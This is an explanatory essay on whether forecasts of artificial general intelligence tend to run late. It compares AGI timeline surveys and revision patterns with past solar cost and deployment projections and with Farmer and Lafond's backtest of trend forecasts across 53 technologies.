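# Timelines to artificial general intelligence: whether forecasts run late, and what technology trends show

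## What an AGI forecast claims and how its accuracy can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. AI researchers, forecasting platforms and the heads of AI companies have all published estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines. Over the past five years, most timelines have become shorter. Many forecasts of lesser AI milestones have already come due, and a large share gave dates that were too late. For two decades, energy analysts similarly expected the cost of solar power to fall more slowly than it did. Whether these errors are evidence that AGI will also come earlier than forecasters now expect depends first on what an AGI forecast states, and then on why the errors happened.

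### A spread of dates, and an event

A timeline forecast spreads probability over future dates. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 50% within fifteen and 90% within sixty. Forecasts are usually reported by their median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected three such pairs of date and probability from each researcher they surveyed, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and took their published median from the average of those curves.

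A median leaves out most of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher well known for expecting AGI soon, still gives a good deal of weight to long timelines. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* and the discussion below it break down his forecast for AI that transforms the world: a 28% chance during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% spread over all later years.

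The most likely single year (the mode) usually comes before the median if a forecast has a long tail of late dates. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the group's old modal year with its new medians and so reported a longer delay than there had been, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

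Forecasts also differ in the event they predict. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the name but gave it a deliberately stricter definition, which Grace and colleagues still use. Under this definition, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt.

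The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), uses another definition. Its organiser gives that definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | HLMI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Occupations that are mainly non-physical |
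| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of equivalent human labour |
| When it counts | When it is feasible | When it is on the market and most of the panel agrees |

The panel's AGI is an easier target than HLMI in the work it covers, the standard it sets and its cost. For example, it does not require a robot that can do plumbing, as HLMI does. The panel's median expert nonetheless gave a later date, saying 2050 in 2026, against the survey's 2047 for HLMI in 2023. The two groups contain different people, and the panel's date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both of those median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their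 unconditional median would be some years later. The institute's footnote makes the comparison less clear, because it describes the target as beating "top human performance", a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

A comparison within one survey better isolates the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents the HLMI question and asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but suspect that some respondents read the occupation question as one about adoption.

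Definitions of AGI also can't always be ranked from easy to hard. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is both too strict and too lax, because a system could lack the robotic skill and still do most remote office jobs, or meet all four parts and still be unable to complete a long project.

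*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that people treat as one: the capability exists somewhere, firms deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But the review also finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. Better definitions would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

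Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and doesn't explain the term. Benaich is unusually willing to score his own predictions (two hits, five partial hits and three misses on the previous year's list), but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to score this prediction.

### Judging a forecast before the event

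AGI forecasts have no track record, because none has been resolved in a way that most people accept. Even the arrival of AGI would give each forecaster only one result, which is little evidence for or against the accuracy of someone who claimed only a 50% chance.

A late error puts an event after the date it happened, and an early error puts it before. A sound forecaster makes plenty of both, since an event should happen before the median forecast date half the time. Bias shows in the balance of late and early errors over many questions. If ten milestones were independent and the medians sound, eight or more would arrive ahead of their medians only about one time in eighteen. But AI milestones are not independent. One advance in language models can bring forward a dozen of them together, so ten late errors may all come from one mistake.

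Analysts therefore rely on three kinds of indirect evidence: nearer milestones, how a forecaster revises the same forecast over time, and forecasts of other technologies.

The most direct of these checks is to score forecasts of nearer milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that forecasters mostly expected progress later than it came. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Such scores can show that a group misjudges the current pace, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI, because people can agree on next year's test results and still disagree about how much more AGI requires. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AGI-like systems by 2030 did about as well on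 questions about 2025 as people who expected them later.

### The revision test

Anyone can check a forecaster's record of revisions before the event. Today's probability should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2036 a 40% chance but fully expects to say 50% next year already has grounds for 50% and should say so now. More precisely, today's probability must equal the average of all the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

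Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied an early version of the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If forecasters use all they know, the direction of their next revision can't be predicted from the last one. In 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests, it could be. Forecasters who had raised a forecast tended to raise it again, as happens when people take in news too slowly.

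The rule holds for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not for the median date. Many careless claims that forecasters "keep pushing the date back" come from confusing the two. If a forecaster believes that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, however long the wait has been, the chance of no AGI after *n* years is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls to one half when *n* is about 13.5. The median date is therefore about 13.5 years away, and if AGI has not arrived a year later, it will still be about 13.5 years away.

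| Date of forecast, with no AGI so far | Median date | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | mid-2040 | 40% |
| Start of 2028 | mid-2041 | 37% |
| Start of 2029 | mid-2042 | 34% |
| Start of 2032 | mid-2045 | 23% |

The median slips one calendar year every year even though the forecaster has made no error. The last column falls in every row because the table shows only the years in which AGI failed to come, so the fall is not the forbidden drift. Over the first year, there is a 95% chance that the probability drops from 40.13% to 36.98%, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 40.13%, the same as the starting probability.

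Other assumptions change how fast the median slips. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model that Tom Davidson built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. Each year is again a trial with a constant chance of success, but the chance is unknown, so every failed year is evidence that it is low. In the simplest version of such a model, every value of the chance is equally likely at the outset, and the median slips two calendar years for each year of failure. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk and Lipson, 1994) describes an opposite pattern, familiar from bus stops. As the wait goes on, a bus becomes more likely to come in the next few minutes but less likely to come at all. If the bus was equally likely to come at any moment of a fixed period, the median slips by half the time spent waiting.

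The median date doesn't move earlier in any of these cases, because the passage of time without AGI only rules out near dates. If a forecaster's median does move earlier, either they have new evidence or their previous forecast was too late given what they already had reason to believe. The same is true if the median stays at the same date as years pass, at least for a forecaster who started from a roughly constant chance of AGI arriving each year.

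The AI Futures Project has pieced together Kokotajlo's past forecasts, which are a real example of this. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018 (inferred from an answer he gave on Metaculus) and 2027 by the end of 2022. It moved 43 years in about four, far too much for the passage of time to explain. It then stayed at 2027 for two years, which under a constant chance of AGI each year would also have required news of faster progress. During 2025 it moved back more than three years, to the end of 2030, so he also saw evidence of slower progress. In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a new estimate of how fast one company's research was advancing, and adds that three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up below 4%.

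A record of revisions cannot by itself show whether a forecaster was responding to news or correcting an earlier error late. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, work out how much the revision test can prove. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging when someone has changed their mind too much. An expected quantity has no such scale, and any sequence of expected values could come from a perfectly rational person who considers a wide enough spread of possibilities. Median dates, the figure most AGI forecasters publish, very likely share this weakness. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small revisions, however regular, is never enough to prove that a forecaster updated irrationally.

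Adding more forecasters helps less than it should, because they read the same news. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, the individuals it follows mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024 and lengthened them in 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 shortened theirs. These reversals are some evidence against the view that forecasters simply update too slowly, which would produce a long run of revisions in one direction. A forecaster can also pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who always gives a 5% chance per year will never make an improper revision, even if the true chance is 1% or 30%.

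### Other technologies, and growth by doubling

Unlike AGI forecasts, forecasts of solar panels, batteries or computer chips include long series of predictions in agreed units with known outcomes. These records can show whether a method such as extending a past trend generally works, and whether experts who depart from the trend tend to do so in one direction. They cannot show that AGI is similar enough to these technologies for the same findings to apply. Nobody has a unit for measuring distance from AGI, as price per watt measures progress in solar panels.

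Most of these comparisons involve quantities that grow or shrink by a steady percentage. A convenient measure of such growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If an AI model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months, it will reach 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. A forecaster who saw the first year's gain of 3 hours and added 3 more each year would predict 10 hours for the third year, about a sixth of the true figure. On an ordinary chart, the true figures form a curve that looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1, 4, 16 and 64 are evenly spaced and steady doubling becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

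The same arithmetic turns a goal into a date. If the goal were tasks of about 1,000 hours, reaching it would take ten doublings, or five years at six months per doubling. If the forecaster set the goal too low and it should be 10,000 hours, that adds only about 20 months. But if the doubling time is a year, reaching the original goal would take ten years.

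## Solar power: two decades of cost and growth projections that were too cautious

Solar power costs less than a thousandth of what it did when the first commercial panels went on sale in 1958. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared past projections of its cost with what happened between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, large computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In a joint exercise called AMPERE, nine modelling teams had reported 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of a solar power system would fall over that decade. The average was 2.6% a year, and every one was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

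Yearly falls compound, so the gap after ten years is much larger than these percentages suggest. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection (100 × 0.974¹⁰), but it actually cost about $20 (100 × 0.85¹⁰). The error can also be measured in years, as in an AGI forecast, by calculating when each rate would have brought the cost down to its actual 2020 level.

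| Yearly fall in cost | Cost left after ten years | Year the cost reaches its true 2020 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% | 2072 |
| 6% (faster than any projection) | 54% | 2036 |
| 10% (solar's rough long-run rate) | 35% | 2025 |
| 15% (what happened) | 20% | 2020 |

The average projection was therefore about half a century late, and even the boldest was at least 16 years late. The 10% row is only a rough guide, because Way and colleagues give that rate for the cost of solar energy over several decades, not for the equipment alone. But it suggests that extending the long-run trend would also have produced a forecast about five years late. Most of the modellers' error came from expecting costs to fall more slowly than they had in the past, and a smaller part came from costs actually falling faster than the past trend.

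### Wright's law

Analysts have two simple ways to extend a cost trend. The general form of Moore's law has cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, has it fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *x* is the total number of units ever produced, *C* the cost of one unit, and *C*₀ and *x*₀ their starting values, then

*C* = *C*₀ × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

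and each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, puts the fall for solar modules at about 23% per doubling of installed capacity, which makes *b* about 0.38. A module that costs $100 will then cost $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and $46 after three. The first doubling might take a few thousand panels and a later one hundreds of millions, but each has the same proportional effect.

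The two laws are hard to tell apart while production grows at a steady rate. Creutzig reports that solar capacity grew by an average of 38% a year between 1998 and 2010. At that pace it doubles roughly every 26 months, so a 23% fall in cost per doubling works out at about 11% a year. When growth slows, the cost keeps falling at the same yearly rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling takes longer. Investing in more production brings costs down sooner only under Wright's law.

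Way and colleagues treat experience as a convenient stand-in for the things that actually lower costs, such as research and general effort. Analysts must also decide whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, different defensible choices lead to materially different projections from the same learning rate.

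Even so, Wright's law did well on solar. Way and colleagues note that a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on a simple version of the law, was far more accurate than any of the model projections of the time. They also tested the law on historical data, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' statistical error bands. These tests, though, used the actual figures for later deployment, which a forecaster in 2010 didn't have. They show that cost is fairly predictable once you know how much the world will build, but not whether you can predict how much it will build.

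### How the models produced the error

Many integrated assessment models already contained Wright's law. The trouble came from what modellers put around it.

In these models, the cost of solar power determines how much is built, and the amount built determines the next cost. Many of the models also assume that planners have perfect foresight. Planners who know that panels will become cheap once enough are made will order a huge number immediately, far faster than factories or electricity grids could handle. To prevent this, modellers limit how quickly deployment can grow. They also set a floor cost, below which the cost can't fall no matter how much solar power is built.

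If costs fall 23% per doubling, a floor set at half the present cost stops the projected decline after fewer than three doublings. Way and colleagues collected the floor costs that modellers reported between 1997 and 2020 and found that real solar costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors.

The assumed floor cost also has a large effect on the results. Creutzig and his colleagues put solar's observed growth and costs into the integrated assessment model REMIND. Solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 with pessimistic floor costs, and up to 50% with more optimistic ones. An earlier comparison of models for the IPCC had projected 5% to 17% in scenarios that kept warming below 2°C. Solar had passed 8% by 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

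Limiting deployment in a model can make its cost projections too high, because costs fall as capacity grows. Suppose a modeller has the learning rate right but lets capacity grow by only 19% a year, when it really grows by 38%. After ten years, modelled capacity is 5.7 times its starting value (2.5 doublings), while actual capacity is 25 times its starting value (4.6 doublings). The modelled cost is then 52% of its starting value, and the true cost is 30%. The overestimated cost reduces the capacity added in the model's next period, which keeps the modelled cost too high. Way and colleagues avoid this loop by fixing the path of deployment in advance and calculating only the costs.

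There must be some limit to how fast the world can build solar plants, and a model without one produces absurd results, but nobody knew what the limit was. Cost floors and growth limits can only raise projected costs and lower projected deployment. When nine teams all guess at such constraints, their errors don't cancel out, so the agreement among 2,905 projections was much weaker evidence than it looked.

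### The International Energy Agency's flat lines

The best-known projections of how much solar power the world would build are in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with actual installations. In each outlook's main scenario, yearly installations stayed at about their current level for decades. Installations then rose, and the agency started its next projection from the higher level but again kept it flat.

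The agency's 2015 outlook is typical. The world had added 130 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of renewable capacity in 2014, and the outlook's main scenario projected additions of 144 GW a year through 2040 (pv magazine, 2015). The world added 800 GW in 2025.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in a column for pv magazine. Projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for renewable electricity were much too low, above all for solar. This was true even of the scenarios that describe what the world would have to do to meet climate goals. In the most ambitious one, published in 2022, yearly solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040. The agency's latest count for 2025 is 634 GW.

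The three reviewers aren't neutral. Their university's energy models project about four times as much solar capacity by 2050 as the agency's most ambitious scenario, and Breyer has criticised the agency for years. But Roger Pielke Jr., who questions the climate-goal scenarios on different grounds, looks at the same data in *Hits and Misses* and agrees that solar far exceeded them.

Koomey finds projections of flat annual installations inconsistent with either explanation of solar's growth. If policy drove the growth, keeping the same policies should sustain it. If falling costs drove it, even flat installations would keep cutting costs, which should raise demand. Suppose the world has 400 GW of solar and adds 100 GW every year. Capacity doubles by year four and again by year twelve, when a module costs about 59% of what it did at the start.

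Both the IEA and Greenpeace underestimated solar growth, so a bias toward fossil fuels can't fully explain the error. Creutzig found that the IEA had projected growth of 16% to 32% a year for a period in which capacity grew by 38% a year, and that Greenpeace's scenarios of 2007 to 2010, the most optimistic available, had growth slowing to between 24% and 32%.

### Expert judgement against trend models

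*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' cost forecasts with those of four simple statistical models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's. It covers six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. The experts' forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range of future costs with probabilities attached. Forecasts from various past years, using the data of the time, were compared with costs in 2019.

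The simple models outperformed the experts. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary with comments from the researchers, reports that their medians were closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. The experts did worse partly because they were overconfident. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

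Yet the models erred in the same direction as the experts. Their median forecasts were higher than the true cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so past data understated how far costs would fall. Forecasts can therefore run late even when they extrapolate a trend, not only when they come from people who distrust it.

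The five-out-of-six result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the six technologies were independent and the median forecasts were sound, at least five would cost less than forecast about one time in nine. But the technologies aren't independent, because several benefited from the same climate policies in the same decade. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. Laura Diaz Anadon, the paper's senior author, also cautions that the technologies are related and the results cover a single period. Her co-author Elena Verdolini says it "remains to be seen" whether costs will keep beating forecasts.

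Experts can still help project costs without forecasting them directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then use the record of similar technologies to turn those ratings into a learning rate. When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with real costs by 83% to 100%.

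### Are scenarios forecasts?

Modellers usually call their results scenarios or projections, and many would object to seeing them scored. A scenario describes what would follow from certain conditions. If the agency wrote that installations would stay level under existing policies, and governments then passed new ones, as they did, the scenario was not wrong. Creutzig mentions Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity, California's requirement that utilities buy renewable power, and households that willingly paid extra for rooftop panels. The models of the time represented climate policy much more simply, for example as a single carbon price across the whole economy.

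Policy can't account for the whole error. Way and colleagues plotted past projections of the cost of solar electricity using only scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation, and these projections were still consistently too high. Solar also outpaced the scenarios built around climate goals. A lack of government effort might explain why the world fell short of such a scenario, but it can't explain why the world exceeded one.

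The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewables, which are forecasts in the ordinary sense, and Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found the same pattern in them. After a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015, the agency forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Paolo Frankl, head of its renewables division, replied that flat growth was not the only possibility and pointed to an "accelerated case" with 29% more capacity. He also argued that low costs did not yet mean renewables could survive without supportive policies. In December 2022 the agency made what it called its "largest ever upward revision". Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, calculated that the agency now expected 76% more growth than it had two years earlier.

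A better defence is that the same modellers did reasonably well with other technologies. Way and colleagues say that projections for mature technologies such as fossil fuels were better. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, so a forecast of little change is a good one. Few technologies have costs that fall steeply for decades. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A modeller who treated solar as an ordinary technology was therefore applying a rule that usually works. This defence is weaker by 2010, because solar costs had then been falling for half a century.

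Energy modellers were less cautious about some other energy sources. According to Pielke, the agency's outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, a projection it had substantially scaled back by 2010, and nuclear power has fallen short of all the agency's climate-goal scenarios since 2010. Solar is the famous case because the forecasts missed by so much. Choosing it as an example means choosing a case where forecasts are known to have run late, so it can't show by itself that technology forecasts generally do.

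### Recent projections

Since 2025 the errors have become more mixed. In October of that year the IEA cut its forecast of renewable capacity additions for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, mainly because of China and the United States. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reports that solar accounted for more than 70% of the cut. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* lowers the forecast for American solar by almost 40%, because of an earlier end to tax credits, restrictions on foreign suppliers and stricter permitting on federal land.

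This time the revision was too small. In *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, Øvrebø (2026) reports much lower forecasts for 2026 from the IEA and the research firm BloombergNEF.

| Solar capacity added in the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW | Slightly less than in 2025 | Nearly 700 GW |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | | 649 GW | |
| IEA, November 2026 | 634 GW (actual) | 547 GW | 632 GW |
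| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | | 556 GW | 658 GW |

The agency's forecast for 2025 was slightly too low, as its forecasts usually are. For 2026, it first expected a slight dip and now expects a 14% fall, which would be the first in more than a decade. In August, BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW for the year. If its new figure is right, that forecast was 17% too high.

The cause was a change of policy in June 2025, when China replaced fixed payments for solar electricity with competitive auctions. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports that China's solar installations in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year before. Frankl's point about policy seems more convincing now than it did in 2016. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets approaching saturation, with solar plants having to switch off for more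 hours to protect the grid. Modellers had long included similar limits in their projections, but had them take effect decades too early.

Growth showed signs of slowing before China's fall. According to figures from the trade body SolarPower Europe, reported by PV Tech, growth in yearly installations dropped from 85% to 32% and then 12% in three successive years. Evans had acknowledged in 2016 that the agency's forecast of flat growth might one day prove right, since new technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve, growing rapidly at first and levelling off later. The agency's critics may now be too optimistic. In their column, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the world to reach 1,000 GW of new solar a year between 2025 and 2030, over 50% more than either the IEA or BloombergNEF now forecasts for 2030.

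*Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025, with Breyer as a co-author) gathers cost projections from 114 studies, most of them published since 2020, and cites recent work that finds many projections for solar and batteries still too pessimistic. But under Wright's law, slower building means slower falls in cost. The world has a little over 3,000 GW of solar capacity, and the IEA expects another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which is slightly more than one doubling. At 23% per doubling, module costs would fall by about a quarter over the six years, or roughly 5% a year. A projection of 5% a year was far too cautious in 2010 but may be about right for the next few years.

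## Fifty-three technologies: how well a past trend predicts the future

Extending the long-run trend would have predicted solar costs much better than the energy models did, but that result covers only one technology over one decade. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the same method on 53 technologies, from transistors and polyester fibre to milk and beer. They wanted to know how large the method's errors usually are, and whether a forecaster can estimate their likely size in advance.

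### A random walk with drift

Their model is the general form of Moore's law with noise added. Taking the logarithm of cost turns the law's steady percentage fall into a steady subtraction. If *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A drift of −0.10 means cost falls by about 10% a year. The noise *n*(*t*) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*.

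Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift, in which shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. Analysts more often fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's departure from it as temporary. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

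A forecast of the cost τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and continues the average change of the past *m* years. It can go wrong in two ways.

- New shocks will arrive. There will be τ of them, each with variance *K*². The variances of independent shocks add up, which gives *K*²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong, because it is an average of *m* noisy changes. Such an average has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the mistake τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives *K*²τ²/*m*.

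Past shocks cause the second error and future shocks cause the first, so the two are independent and their variances also add:

variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Suppose that *K* is 0.15, the figure for solar modules, and that the forecaster has 20 past changes to work from. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/*m* is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58. This error is in the logarithm of the cost, so it corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in either direction, and about one forecast in three will miss by more. If the technology improves by 10% a year, an error of 0.58 equals nearly six years of progress. A cost target forecast to be reached in ten years could easily be reached in four or in sixteen.

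With only five past changes on record, the typical error rises to 0.82, or about eight years. Way and colleagues point out that the error grows slowly at first and faster once τ exceeds *m*, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. For a series of AI test results that began five years ago, this happens when the forecast looks more than five years ahead.

### The backtest

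The noise in real cost data is not independent from year to year. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one, partly because yearly figures are averages over twelve months, which blurs a shock across two years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

*n*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + θ*v*(*t* − 1)

Here the *v*'s are independent shocks and θ is the share that carries over. The central forecast stays the same, but the errors are larger because shocks in the same direction now cluster. For long records and distant dates, the variance of the errors grows by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 at θ = 0.63, the value they settled on. In the solar-like example, their full formula raises the typical error from 0.58 to 0.78. An error of 0.78 is a factor of 2.2 in cost, or nearly eight years of progress.

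To test this, Farmer and Lafond went back to every possible year in each technology's history, estimated the drift and the noise from the six years of costs up to that point, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise and by the growth in error that the formula predicts, so that errors for transistors and for milk should follow the same distribution. Forecasts made in neighbouring years share most of their data, so they provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial data sets from their model and checked whether the real errors looked like the artificial ones.

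When the model let noise carry over from one year to the next, squared errors grew with time as the formula predicts. Without any carry-over, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond also found that using more years of past data, up to 16, made the forecasts better. This is good evidence that trends tend to last, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if trends often broke.

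The value of θ is a weak point. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged about 0.25, but their tests mostly reject that value. The higher value may compensate for something the model omits, such as drifts that change over time. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

For AGI forecasts, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. In forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction. Further ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend had predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. So trend forecasts did not generally run late, and over long periods they may have run a little early. The solar projections ran late mainly because modellers expected slower progress than the trend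 implied. This test therefore gives no reason to move an AGI forecast earlier if it already extends current AI trends. The simple models in the comparison with expert forecasts did tend to run late, but that comparison covered only six energy technologies.

### Faster progress, noisier progress

Technologies that improve quickly also improve less evenly. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the noise *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They know of no reason to have expected this. Investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

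The table applies their line to ten-year forecasts based on 20 past changes, ignoring carry-over. Rates are in logarithms, so 0.50 a year means a fall of about 39% a year.

| Yearly improvement | Noise (*K*) | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | Factor of 1.15 | 7 years |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Factor of 1.5 | 3.7 years |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Factor of 4.7 | 3.1 years |

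If noise had nothing to do with speed, a technology that improved five times as fast would have a date error one fifth as large. Instead the date error hardly shrinks between the second row and the third. (Solar is noisier than the line predicts for its speed, which is why its date error came out larger above.)

Fast doubling therefore limits the error in an AI forecast when the target is set too low, but it does much less to limit the error from noise in the trend itself. The computing power used to train AI models has grown several-fold a year, faster than anything in the table, and the fitted line is least reliable for the fastest trends. Only five of the 53 technologies became cheaper by 30% or more a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

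### Time or production?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law, using 51 of the same technologies. The Wright's law forecasts had the advantage of using the true figures for later production, but they were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

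Lafond and colleagues trace this to the steady growth of production, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Cumulative production grows even more steadily, because one good or bad year changes a large total very little. By their formula, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only 22% as much as that of production itself.

These histories therefore contain little evidence on what happens to costs when production slows. AI's progress has likewise come during a long rise in spending, so a forecaster who extends the trend by date also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that spending will keep rising.

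### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Steady improvers are a minority. For "the vast majority" of technologies, according to Way and colleagues, costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant.

The price of coal stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years even though mining methods improved enormously, because miners used up the easy seams and needed the better methods to reach the rest. Physics also limits how much generators can save on fuel. A typical coal plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling that share would only halve the fuel needed. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

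Carbon capture also seems not to have become cheaper, though the evidence is weaker. Oil companies have pumped captured carbon dioxide into old reservoirs since 1972 to force out more oil, but they keep most of the costs confidential.

Nuclear power is the most instructive case because it started at almost the same time as solar. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. While solar modules became more than a thousand times cheaper, American nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Forecasters were wrong about nuclear power too, but in the other direction. They expected it to become cheap too soon, and for several decades they underestimated its cost in the United States by about a factor of three.

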